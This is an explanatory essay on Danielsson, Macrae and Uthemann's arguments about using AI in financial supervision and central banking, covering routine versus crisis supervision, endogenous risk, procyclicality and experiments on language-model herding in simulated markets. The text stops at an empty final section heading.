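# Robert Macrae and co-authors on AI in financial supervision and "AI as a central banker"

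## What did Macrae and his co-authors argue, and why do they think AI suits routine supervision?

Public authorities check that each bank or other financial firm is sound and follows the rules (microprudential supervision), and they try to keep the whole financial system stable (macroprudential policy). Since 2017 Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (LSE), have argued that artificial intelligence will do the first job well and cheaply but becomes dangerous when an authority gives it the second. They also think that a machine that gets very good at managing day-to-day risk may leave the system calmer in most years but more exposed to rare disasters.

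### Who wrote what

Macrae co-wrote only some of this line of work. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) set out their joint case in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*, a special paper of the Centre. They then presented it to a wider public in *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a column on the economics site VoxEU. The column appeared in March 2020, according to Models and Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and financial stability*, Danielsson's list of his own writings. The academic version, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022), came last, in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*. A note in the article dates its first version to November 2017, so it is the special paper reworked over four years. Its list of dangers is nearly the same: procyclicality (the strengthening of booms and busts), events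 nobody had thought of, misplaced trust, and people who search the rules for gaps.

Danielsson alone wrote two other columns with confusingly similar titles, *Artificial intelligence and the stability of markets* (2017) and *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* (July 2023). Danielsson and Uthemann thank Macrae for comments in a later paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), but he is not an author.

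AI is a small part of what Macrae has published. LSE Research Online lists eleven items by him, all co-written with Danielsson, and only one has AI in its title. The others include pieces on why macroprudential policy can become procyclical, how macroprudential and microprudential goals conflict, and how macroprudential policy ignores political risk. Much of the argument about AI already appears in these pieces.

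### Two kinds of work, two kinds of risk

A microprudential supervisor might check a bank's quarterly return to confirm that the bank holds the required capital against its loans, while a macroprudential authority would ask what happens if forty banks own the same bonds and all try to sell them in the same week.

Daníelsson and colleagues use "micro" and "macro" a little differently from the official terms. Their "micro" problem includes banks' in-house risk management, and their "macro" problem includes private concerns such as whether a large insurer will stay solvent over decades. They distinguish the two by how often the event in question happens and how clearly an action leads to a result.

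This argument relies on a distinction that Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin proposed in 2002. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system, and people's reactions do not change it, so past data can give a decent estimate. In 2017, Danielsson and colleagues gave the example of a lottery ticket, whose one-in-a-million chance of winning does not depend on how buyers feel about it. Market participants create endogenous risk by reacting to events and to one another. In a bank run, for example, depositors queue because others are queuing, and a bank that looked fine can run out of cash within days.

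Macrae and his co-authors concede that, strictly speaking, almost all financial risk is endogenous, because prices move when people trade. But they think a supervisor can safely treat risk as exogenous where each decision is too small to move anything else, as with the daily limits on a single trader. Their whole case for AI in routine supervision depends on that approximation. So does their case against using AI at higher levels, because the approximation gets worse from the trading desk to the bank to the financial system.

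In their 2020 VoxEU column, Macrae and his co-authors called the AI BoB, the "Bank of England Bot". "Micro BoB" supervises firms and "macro BoB" protects the financial system as a whole. The column is more favourable to BoB than its reputation as a warning might suggest. Macrae and his co-authors expected BoB to help with forecasting and monetary policy analysis as well as supervision. They thought it would be particularly useful in a liquidity crisis, when a central bank has hours or days to respond, because BoB would gather and sift the data while people made the decisions.

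### Why routine supervision suits a machine

Daníelsson and colleagues describe AI as a computer algorithm that makes decisions a person would otherwise make, in pursuit of objectives someone has given it. It works best with a single decision-maker, a known and fixed goal, fixed rules and a limited list of possible moves. Board games come close to meeting these conditions. Given only the rules of Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than any human in less than 48 hours by playing against itself. Routine supervision is more like Go than most government work is.

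A microprudential authority works from a rulebook that sets out what a bank must, may and may not do. Programmers can turn much of that text into formal logic, and a machine can then check a bank's reported position against it. The authority can also use the translated rules to look for contradictions, and a bank can use them to check a practice through a programming interface. In 2017 Macrae and his co-authors pointed to work of this kind for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and wrote that the rulebook bot usually answered compliance questions faster and more accurately than human supervisors. They gave no error rates, so this is only a sign of promise.

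According to the 2022 article, the rulebook also supplies most, but not all, of the objective, which defines success for the machine. Macrae and his co-authors say the supervisor has almost complete access to a bank's internal information, and that the events of interest, such as a breached limit or a large loss on one position, happen repeatedly. This repetition lets the machine estimate how likely each event is. It also exposes the machine's mistakes quickly and with little harm, because similar cases soon follow.

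The argument depends heavily on that last step. In routine control, Danielsson and colleagues wrote, it does not matter how the engine reached its answer, because people can judge it by its repeated results. The 2022 version partly concedes a problem with this when it says that market participants need to understand the AI in micro decisions too, if only to avoid legal challenges. A bank that has just been fined will not accept the AI's excellent average record as the reason. Opacity is therefore a smaller problem in routine work than in crisis policy, but still a problem.

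The remaining step is the most technical, and probably the most important. A large supervisory problem splits into small ones. Suppose the supervisor chooses a limit *a*ᵢ for each position *i*, and suppose the expected loss *L*ᵢ on that position depends on its own limit and on nothing else. Then

min Σ *L*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) = Σ min *L*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)

or in words: choosing all the limits together gives the same answer as choosing each one separately. The saving is enormous. With ten possible limits for each of twenty positions, a joint search has 10²⁰ combinations to consider, while twenty separate searches have 200 options between them. But the equality breaks down once *L*ᵢ depends on the other limits as well, as it does when one bank's forced sale pushes down the price of what another bank holds. That is endogenous risk again, this time in symbols.

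Macrae and his co-authors say that local solutions add up to an acceptable global one in most of a bank's risk management, provided that someone has properly identified the shared exposures. Somebody has to know which exposures are shared before the AI can safely ignore the rest, and identifying them across several banks already involves some macroprudential work.

Private firms were the first to adopt AI. Daníelsson and colleagues name BlackRock's Aladdin and MSCI's RiskMetrics as widely used risk platforms that rely on AI of the micro kind. Even in 2017, they saw no obvious technical obstacle to the authorities using AI too, but they expected politics, law and habit to slow adoption, for instance where national agencies refuse to make their data compatible.

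### Which tasks qualify

"Micro" and "macro" are the two ends of a range, and much central bank work lies between them. In 2023 Danielsson placed the reports and forecasts of PhD-level economists in the middle, because they are harder than checking compliance but a machine can learn from a long record of similar research. Danielsson and Uthemann then set out six questions for placing a task on this range, which appear in the June 2024 revision of their paper. Is there enough data to learn from? Do the rules stay fixed, or does the regulator change them in response to events (they call this mutability)? Are the objectives clear? Could one official take the decision, or does it need a committee or several institutions? If the decision causes damage, can a human being be held responsible? How bad are the consequences of a mistake?

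They applied the questions to a range of tasks. Five of their rows give the picture:

| Task | Data | Mutability | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | Single | Mostly clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Moderate |
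| Resolution of a small failed bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly single | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Resolution of a large failed bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Full | Complex and conflicting | Multiple and international | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

These entries are the judgement of two experts, who did not test any system against them. They also do not weight the six questions, which makes the middle rows hard to judge. With a small failed bank, the goal is clear and the damage limited, but data are scarce and the rules may change, so it is unclear whether an authority should use AI. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could at least compare many ways of winding up the bank and find the cheapest. That sounds sensible, but it does not settle who makes the choice.

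### "999 days out of 1,000"

In their VoxEU column, Macrae and his co-authors expect micro BoB to be "highly successful on 999 days out of 1,000". Markets open on about 250 days a year, so the exception would come about once every four years.

The authors did not estimate this figure, and it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily. If the bad day meant a systemic crisis, the figure would be far too high, because they estimate that a typical rich country has such a crisis once in 43 years, or about once in 10,750 trading days. Danielsson and Uthemann later reused the phrase to make a different point, that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand and survival on the remaining one.

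If we take the number at face value, though, we can see why a good record can mislead. If each day carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, an authority that tries the system for a year has a 78% chance of seeing no failures. Even after four years, the chance is still about 37%. A count of good days also leaves out how much a failure costs. If BoB saves a million pounds on each of 999 days, a single billion-pound failure costs more than all those savings combined.

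### What authorities use AI for now

In the 2020 column, Macrae and his co-authors also forecast that cost savings would lead central banks to use AI in more of their core work. They thought the technology was mostly ready and that institutional inertia was the main obstacle, which the savings would overcome. They gave no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong, but six years is long enough to start assessing it.

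They were right about how widely AI would spread, though the change seems to have come late and fast. Nine of the 35 supervisory authorities surveyed by the trade publication Central Banking said they used no AI, which leaves about 74% that did, up from 24.2% a year earlier (*Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, 2026). With so few respondents, a different mix of authorities could account for part of the jump. Central banks' own risk departments are further behind. In 2026, 39.6% of 48 respondents had no AI, according to Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*.

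Supervisors also trail the firms they supervise in adopting AI. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only two in ten regulators reported "advanced AI adoption", and financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice their rate, Reuters reported in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had already told authorities to "raise their game" as users of AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BIS urges central banks to reconsider approach to AI* (2025).

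Current uses of AI are more modest than BoB. Supervisors use AI most for summarising, and risk departments use it mainly for research, drafting and transcription. Some uses are closer to supervision itself. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies that use AI to monitor exposures and communication, and Central Banking's sponsored article *Regtech and suptech in central banks 2026 case studies* describes AI that flags anomalies for human experts. In all these uses, AI assists staff and does not close cases itself.

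AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little human help, would be the natural way for AI to move from assisting supervisors to making decisions. S&P Global finds only a handful of supervisors prototyping and testing them, on low-risk tasks, though it also cites a Cambridge figure of around 28% that includes pilots. It names data as the chief bottleneck, because supervisors generally lack the detailed real-time data that private firms use and struggle with the quality of what they have. That is a difficulty for the three authors' argument, which counted plentiful data among the main reasons why AI suits supervision. They did mention inconsistent records and incompatible systems in their 2022 article, but as a minor problem that time would fix, and progress so far has been slow.

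The US Federal Reserve also separates AI assistance from decision-making at its highest level. Fed governor Cook (2026), in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, told an audience at Stanford in May that the Fed's rate-setting committee does not use AI in developing or setting policy. Cook also described trials in which staff from the Board and all twelve regional Reserve Banks built agents for financial-stability analysis. In one project, the agents searched more systematically than the Fed's standard methods do for risks that spread through networks of firms, mostly because staff lack the capacity to analyse such networks at scale. Other prototypes chose and ran large numbers of stress scenarios. Macrae and his co-authors recommended something very similar in their 2017 paper, which proposed that AI scan the system for known types of weakness and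 advise the people in charge, even though they are considered pessimists about AI in macroprudential work of this kind. In the approaches Cook found most promising, several agents confer and have to consider contrary views, and researchers can then check the result.

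## Would an AI supervisor fail in a financial crisis?

In their VoxEU column, Macrae and his co-authors called a standby AI engine for assessing the situation in a crisis "invaluable". But they doubted that BoB could see a crisis coming or decide what to do once it arrived.

Their view of how BoB would compare with people at these jobs has changed. In 2017 Daníelsson and colleagues thought human supervisors were less likely to miss endogenous risk, because they know the history and the institutions and reason well with theory. In the 2020 column they expected BoB to miss the dangerous surprises "just like its human counterparts". By 2022 Daníelsson and colleagues were making a narrower claim than in 2017, that people's advantage lay mainly in responding to a crisis, because officials can revise their goals during one and a machine with fixed objectives cannot.

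### People react to the supervisor

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1974 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control (Goodhart's law). Suppose a supervisor's AI finds that banks with a low ratio of debt to capital rarely fail, so it caps that ratio. Banks can then take on the same exposure through derivatives, which the rule counts differently. The ratio improves but the risk doesn't fall, so the ratio stops predicting failures. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect banks to use AI to find gaps like this in the rules.

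Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such patterns break down. People make decisions with the current rules in mind, so their behaviour under one set of rules can be a poor guide to their behaviour under another (the Lucas critique). If depositors had stayed calm for decades whenever a bank announced a loss, an AI trained on that data might conclude that deposit insurance is a waste of money. But the depositors stayed calm because they were insured, and if the government withdrew the insurance, they would queue to take their money out.

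The 2022 article states the argument more exactly. A supervisor wants to know what an action *a* does to an outcome *y* when the system is in state *x*. If nobody has ever taken *a* in state *x*, no amount of past data can supply the answer. A machine that learns from the data alone has only a "reduced form", a summary of which things moved together but not why. In *AI and financial stability*, Daníelsson (2025) called neural networks a "super VAR", after the vector autoregressions that central banks use for forecasting. He argued that the networks would need policy experiments in their training data, but central banks do not run experiments on panics.

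Economists address this with structural models, which use what people want and believe to predict how they would react to a rule they have never faced. In 2022 the three authors thought an AI would have trouble doing the same, because it would need economic theory and a grasp of abstract concepts. That premise is less plausible now. Lucas was also criticising models that human economists had built, so his critique is a reason to distrust AI in particular only if people have a better way of knowing how others will react.

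### One crisis in 43 years

The authors' figure of one systemic crisis in 43 years comes from an International Monetary Fund database. At that rate, the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have about 44 crises in total over 50 years. That is a tiny sample for machine learning, and the effective sample is even smaller because many of the database's entries are the 2008 crisis, counted once for each country it hit.

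Each crisis is also partly unique. After every one, authorities and banks change the rules and their own habits to prevent a repeat, so the next crisis tends to start somewhere else. The financial system produces vast amounts of data, but nearly all of it describes ordinary days. Little of it shows how far a price falls when a large holder has to sell in a panic, or whether a particular bank will hoard cash. Danielsson suspects that the banks themselves do not know how they would react.

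Access to data is another problem, because most data never leave the bank that created them. A supervisor that receives some may be allowed to use them to check compliance but not to control risk, and agencies are reluctant to share data with one another, even within one country. Danielsson and Uthemann say that before 2008 nobody was deliberately collecting the data needed to spot the danger, and that the law prevented authorities from pooling much of the data that existed.

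Danielsson and Uthemann call the result "wrong-way risk". An AI earns trust on routine work, where it has plenty of data, and authorities then rely on it in a crisis, where it has almost none. This seems right to me only about learning from past crises. Much depends on whether an AI can learn in other ways, which I discuss below.

### A small loss that did more damage than a large one

The third reason is that crises come from unknown unknowns. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can put odds on what might happen, from uncertainty, where we cannot, and the three authors class systemic crises as uncertainty. Their main example compares two losses.

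In the years before 2008, US lenders had made about 1.2 trillion dollars of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Suppose half of the borrowers had defaulted and the lenders had recovered half of the money. The loss would have been

1.2 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = 300 billion dollars

and actual losses were much smaller. On 19 October 1987, by contrast, US shares fell by about 23% in a day and their owners lost about 600 billion dollars, or 1.4 trillion in the money of the 2022 article. Yet the 1987 crash did practically no harm to the wider economy, while the threat of the smaller loss brought the financial system to its knees.

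The difference lay in who bore the losses and who could see them. In 1987 anyone could look up a share price, and many shareholders had bought with their own money, so a 23% fall made them poorer without making them default. A bank with $4 of capital for every $100 of assets is insolvent after a 4% loss. Banks had also packaged subprime mortgages into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay out from a pool of loans, and had often guaranteed to supply cash if other funding ran out. When house prices fell, the banks risked having to supply that cash. Nobody could tell which banks had the most to lose, so lenders became reluctant to lend to any of them.

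According to Danielsson and colleagues, an AI trying to spot this in 2007 would have had to scan the world's financial system for long-term assets funded with short-term money, and notice the guarantees. It would then have had to work out how house prices affect defaults, how defaults that happen together affect the value of CDOs, and what would happen when buyers disappeared. They thought an AI could conceivably manage each step but was very unlikely to put them all together, and national authorities would also have had to let it look.

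Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely the AI is to succeed at each step. With four independent steps, an AI that has a 50% chance at each would complete all four about 6% of the time, compared with 81% for one that has a 95% chance at each.

The comparison with 1987 also has a weakness. Macrae and his co-authors treat the crash as a known kind of risk, but Danielsson's later lectures list portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell, among its causes. When many funds followed this strategy, their sales pushed prices down further, which is a form of endogenous risk. Few people had expected a 23% fall in one day, so surprise alone does not explain why one event became a systemic crisis and the other did not. Debt and hidden exposures matter at least as much, and a supervisor can look for both in advance.

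### Can newer AI give a warning?

One objection is that human regulators also missed the subprime chain, as the authors admitted in 2017. An authority deciding whether to use AI needs to know whether its staff would do better with it, and AI could still help them even if it missed some crises.

The 2020 column allowed that BoB could perhaps make up for missing data by training on simulated scenarios, and expected it to handle known-unknowns, dangers that people have thought of, much better than humans. But a simulated economy contains only the kinds of behaviour its designers put in. An AI can learn Go by playing itself because its opponent's goal is always to win, but it has no such information about the goals of a frightened pension fund, and new kinds of investor keep joining the market.

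AI can also read the news. Kellner, Lang and colleagues, in *A SPOT in the dark*, a European Central Bank working paper of July 2026, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sort about a million *Financial Times* articles published since 2005. It discarded those that were not about economics or finance, then picked out the ones that described a possible trigger for serious trouble in the euro area. It scored the probability and severity of each trigger from 0 to 3. The SPOT indicator for a month is the average of the two scores multiplied together, over all *N* economic and financial articles:

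SPOT = (1/*N*) Σ probability × severity

An article that describes no trigger counts as zero. The indicator peaked around the start of the 2008 crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Adding it to models of how badly growth might turn out one quarter and one year ahead improved their fit more than adding established measures of financial stress or policy uncertainty did. The improvement was greater when the researchers combined the indicator with a measure of existing weaknesses in the financial system.

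This is useful, but it falls short of the Cyprus Mail's August 2026 report that SPOT could identify threats before they materialised. A peak around the start of a crisis leaves little time to prevent it. The model placed 58% of the triggers one to three months ahead and only 0.2% of them more than a year ahead, whereas the weaknesses behind a crisis build up over years. It also gave an April 2025 article about US tariffs and a Wall Street rout the top score for both probability and severity, but no systemic crisis followed in the euro area.

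Hindsight is also a problem, because GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023 and include accounts of how the 2008 crisis turned out. Kellner and colleagues told the model to use only what was in each article, which reduces the problem but cannot erase what the model has learned. The rise in SPOT during the 2026 war in the Middle East avoids this problem because it came after the training data end, but newspapers were already covering the war by then. An indicator built from news can gather scattered worries faster than a person could, but it misses any danger that no journalist has written about. The ECB (2026) describes such AI text tools as a complement to expert judgement and stress tests.

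The authors' premise about abstract theory has fared worst. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and were solving research problems in theoretical physics. They can also build economic models. Daníelsson himself gives an example from January 2025, when the Bank of Canada estimated that a 25% US tariff would cut GDP by 6%. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek took 12 seconds to build its own model, which put the fall at 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%. We can't tell from this which estimate was better, but it is hard to maintain that AI cannot work with economic theory.

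The scarcity of data is now the strongest of the three reasons. Even a brilliant theorist who writes down ten models of a bank run, all consistent with the past, needs more evidence to choose between them. But part of the scarcity comes from agencies refusing to share data, which is a political problem they could fix. The Lucas critique is still a valid warning about any forecast of how people will respond to a new policy, but it is no longer a reason to think that humans forecast better than AI. Unknown-unknowns remain a problem for both humans and machines. But the subprime chain is now a poor example of what AI must miss, because economists already understood each kind of link in it, and a capable AI with access to the records might well have connected them.

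### Run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann have since turned to the different question of what happens in a crisis when the banks use AI. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), they answer it with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

The players are financial institutions that have just suffered a shock, and each must decide whether to run or stay. Running means selling risky assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding. Staying means holding on, or even buying what others are selling. An institution that runs will have needlessly sold good assets cheaply if no crisis comes, but one that stays may fail if a crisis does come. Whether it comes depends largely on how many institutions run, so each one's decision to run gives the others a stronger reason to run too. Economists call this strategic complementarity.

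A simplified version for one bank shows how the choice works. Let *p* be the probability it gives to a crisis, *c* the cost of running when none comes, and *L* the extra loss from staying when one does. The bank should run if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If staying in a crisis costs 99 times as much as running needlessly, the bank should run as soon as it thinks a crisis is more than 1% likely.

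AI lets banks process news faster, so they revise *p* within seconds or minutes. If they use similar data, they revise it in the same direction at about the same time. When rivals can sell quickly, a bank also loses more by waiting, which raises *L* and lowers the point at which running makes sense. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the value of speed with the collapse of the investment firm Archegos. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

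The same speed helps when the shock is small. If the banks' systems all stay, they buy quickly and stop the fall before it gets serious. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises more violent. They expect a collapse that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours, though these times are conjecture, since there has not yet been an AI-driven banking crisis to test them against. The kind of AI may also matter. In *Ex Machina* (2025), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues ran an experiment with simulated fund investors and found that one type of AI withdrew too much money, while another disagreed more and was harder to predict.

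The authorities can make a bank less likely to run by promising that the central bank will lend promptly, because the bank then has less to lose by staying. If the promise cuts *L* from 99 times *c* to 9 times *c*, the bank runs only when it thinks a crisis is more than 10% likely. The promise has to be credible and the money has to arrive in time, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann think poorly prepared authorities make crises more likely.

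### From rejecting macroprudential AI to building it

In February 2025 Danielsson, writing alone, turned this into five recommendations in VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability*. He said authorities should build in-house expertise and their own AI systems, and put AI at the centre of their financial stability divisions instead of leaving it to the IT department. They should also acquire systems that can communicate directly with private firms' AI, set up liquidity facilities that trigger automatically, and outsource critical AI functions to vendors.

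The first and last of these conflict, as Danielsson recognises, because outsourcing can stop staff from building the skills they need and makes the authority dependent on a few suppliers. By September, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he and Uthemann favoured vendors based in the authority's own country. To get round the legal limits on sharing data, they also proposed federated learning, in which each agency trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the model weights.

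Direct links to private AI are the most interesting of the proposals because they directly address the data problem. A supervisor could ask a bank's system what it would do if bond prices fell by 10%, feed the answers from many banks back to all of them, and see whether their responses stabilise or lead to a run. Nobody could run such a test with the banks' chief executives. The answers would be reliable only if the systems behaved the same way in tests as they do with real money, and a bank would have an obvious interest in appearing calm.

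Automatic lending addresses Danielsson's worry that a bank's AI may act before its chief executive can call the central bank. If everyone knows that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a set amount, strategies that pay off only after a larger fall become less attractive. But publishing the trigger could bring back Goodhart's problem, since banks may take more risk if they know where the support begins. Danielsson accepts that a badly designed facility would encourage this, and he and Uthemann suggest setting collateral requirements in advance.

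This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 article, in which the three authors advised authorities to scrutinise macroprudential AI heavily and to reject it if any of the problems they had described became pertinent. They suspected that technology would never overcome those problems, so in practice their advice comes close to a ban. They also warned that a macroprudential AI would create visible trigger points around which market participants could coordinate. Three years later Danielsson recommended visible triggers, arguing that they can prevent a run.

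Part of the conflict is only apparent. A facility that lends when a price crosses a threshold doesn't need AI. Promising banks support also gives them a reason to stay, whereas threatening restrictions gives them a reason to leave early. And an AI that only gathers and analyses information for officials is close to what the three authors welcomed in their 2020 column. But in their 2025 policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann go further and describe what is essentially macro BoB, a central bank AI that would watch for weaknesses, try out interventions on the banks' systems during a crisis and then carry out the best one, either automatically or under human supervision.

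The alternative to AI changed between the two pieces of advice. In 2022 the authors were comparing an AI with human officials who had time to think. In 2025 Danielsson and Uthemann assumed that private firms would adopt AI whatever the authorities did, and that a committee might meet after the damage was done. That is a good argument for deciding on emergency lending in advance, but a weaker one for letting an AI choose the intervention, because crisis data are as scarce as they were in 2022 and acting faster does not fix that.

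Macrae did not co-write any of this later work on AI and crises. He wrote a column with Danielsson in October 2025, but it was about the boom in AI investment, so the 2022 article is still the latest work on macroprudential AI that all three wrote together.

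## Would AI make banks and regulators act alike and deepen booms and busts?

A central bank could still face this problem even if it followed the three authors' advice to keep AI out of crisis decisions and use it only for routine supervision. The problem arises when many banks and their supervisors use good risk models at the same time, even if no model malfunctions.

### From better models to a joint sale

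The financial system amplifies booms and busts even without AI. Banks lend more freely in good times, and capital rules can encourage this. Under risk-sensitive rules, a bank multiplies its loans by a risk weight and holds capital against the result. Daníelsson and colleagues point out that the weights depend on defaults, which are rare in a boom. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its weighted loans. At a weight of 50%, £100 million of loans needs £4 million of capital. If a few good years bring the weight down to 25%, the same £4 million supports £200 million of loans. When defaults rise, the weight rises too, and the bank has to cut its lending just as credit is becoming scarce elsewhere.

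The three authors expect AI to add to this by making banks more alike. Most banks pursue much the same goal, which is to earn as much as they can within limits on risk. A better model brings a bank closer to the best portfolio for that goal, and so closer to every other bank with a good model. If each bank's portfolio is within a distance *d* of the best one, no two of them can be more than 2*d* apart, and that limit shrinks as the models improve.

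Supervisors using AI would also push banks to become more alike. In their VoxEU column, the authors expected BoB to favour standard processes and whichever methods had performed best. If an AI compared the risk systems of fifty banks and identified the best one, the obvious next step would be to ask the other forty-nine banks to match it. Daníelsson and colleagues add that supervisors with better information may also want more say over how much risk each firm takes, which would remove another difference between firms. They accept that regulation and industry practice have been making banks more alike for decades, so AI would accelerate an existing trend.

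At first, losses are small, confidence in the models grows, and banks take on more risk. The economist Hyman Minsky summed this up as "stability is destabilising". Then something happens that has no precedent in the models' training data. Because the models learned from the same public data, they react alike, and the banks want to sell the same assets. The sales push prices down, which puts more banks over their risk limits, and those banks sell too. This feedback is endogenous risk, and the banks' similarity makes it worse.

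The weakest assumption in this argument is that firms share a goal. A pension fund that has to pay out in thirty years can buy when a hedge fund has to sell, even if both use the same estimate of risk. Daníelsson and colleagues agree that different goals and perceptions stabilise the system, but they expect firms that measure risk the same way to behave more alike, even if their appetites for risk differ. They don't estimate how many firms would still buy when others have to sell.

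### Calmer markets with worse crashes

The VoxEU column ends with the warning that using AI for control can increase systemic risk by "reducing volatility and fattening the tails". Volatility is the size of typical price moves, and the tails are the rare extreme ones. Some invented numbers show how volatility can fall while the tails get worse.

Take a market with a volatility of 1% a day. Suppose that AI cuts this to 0.5% on 999 days out of 1,000, and that on the remaining day the price falls by 20%. The variance, which is roughly the average squared move, is now

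0.999 × 0.5² + 0.001 × 20² ≈ 0.65

and its square root gives a volatility of about 0.8%. The market looks safer than before, even with the crash included. In a year without a crash it looks safer still, at 0.5%, and a bank that sizes its positions by recent volatility could double them. It would then lose twice as much in the crash.

A second calculation, which is also not the authors' own, shows why it matters whether firms make the same mistakes. Suppose *N* firms each estimate the risk of an asset, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two firms' errors is *r*. The variance of the average error is

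σ² × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*r*]

With 20 firms and unrelated errors (*r* = 0), the term in brackets is 0.05, so the firms' mistakes mostly cancel out. With *r* = 0.8 it is 0.81, and the market is nearly as wrong as a single firm. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the term cannot fall below *r*.

Better models also reduce σ², the variance of each firm's errors, which counts in AI's favour. But twenty firms whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would need σ² to be about one-sixteenth as large for their average to be as accurate as that of twenty independent firms. AI might achieve that on ordinary days, but probably not when something new happens, which is also when firms using it are most likely to make the same errors.

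Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar limit for groups of AI agents that run on the same underlying model. In their mathematics, adding agents can't reduce extreme loss below a minimum level set by the shared model. They chose their numbers for illustration, so their work supports the logic of the argument but can't be used to estimate the size of the danger.

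Daníelsson and colleagues give August 2007 as a real example, citing an article by Khandani and Lo. Quantitative funds, which trade according to computer models, unexpectedly sold at the same time, and their algorithms' responses to one another drove down the prices of certain assets. Daníelsson and colleagues describe these algorithms as "AI-based". Whether or not that label is right, the episode fits the last step of their argument, in which similar strategies lead to a joint sale. It doesn't show that better models had made the funds more alike.

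### Copying others or making the same mistake

Herding, strictly speaking, means ignoring your own information to follow other people, though people often use the word for all of this. Firms that use the same model can act alike without paying attention to one another. Stopping traders from seeing each other's trades would break up a herd, but it wouldn't stop traders with the same faulty model from making the same mistake. The three authors are mostly worried about shared models, but most of the experiments are about herding.

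The most direct test of herding is in Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaging the results. Participants trade an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. The traders say what they would do on each signal, then one of them trades and the price adjusts.

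They ran two versions of the market. In the first, everyone knows there is news about the asset, so the price fully reflects past trades and following your own signal is always profitable. In the second, the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether there is any news, so the price moves too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable.

| Market | Traders | Followed their own signal | Made the same trade whatever the signal |
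|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows there is news | Professionals | 45.7% | 19.0% |
| Everyone knows there is news | Language models | 61.0% | 9.4% |
| Market maker is unsure | Professionals | 50.9% | 12.0% |
| Market maker is unsure | Language models | 97.4% | 0% |
| Market maker is unsure | Language models told when herding pays | 18.7% | 59.5% |

In the remaining cases, traders mostly stayed out of the market on one signal or both. In these runs, the language models herded only when Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable. Without that guidance, whenever the models made the same trade on both signals, they traded against the crowd. The models behind these averages differed widely. In the first market, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed theirs 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals.

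The models' reasons are less reassuring than their results. In one round of the second market, Claude 3.7 avoided herding because it ignored useful evidence. Earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. The model valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, which is what the signal alone implies. But an informed trader should have learned a lot from the earlier trades. By Hansen and Lee's formula, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.3, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Four purchases and one sale make the odds about 11.5 to 1. Even after a bad signal the asset is worth about 83, so the right decision was to buy on either signal.

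A model that reasoned better might therefore herd more. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has since become much better at mathematics. The profit motive would also favour herding. In the second market, the models that Hansen and Lee told when to herd earned an average of 15 lire, the experiment's currency, compared with 3.8 for the others. The models needed detailed guidance to do this, and telling them only to act as professional traders who maximise profit made little difference. No bank could give such guidance in a real market, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But a bank that trained its models to earn more profit might end up with models that herd.

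Hansen and Lee also simulated how such traders would affect prices over 100 trades. In the typical run, the models that herded when herding was profitable brought the price to its true value faster than the professionals or the ordinary models did. In a few runs, the first signals were wrong, the traders followed them, and the price never recovered. By the end, the price was off by 0.13 or less in three-quarters of the runs, but by 99.99 in the worst, on a scale of 0 to 100. The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, but it shows the pattern that Macrae and his co-authors warned about.

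### What if everyone has the same information?

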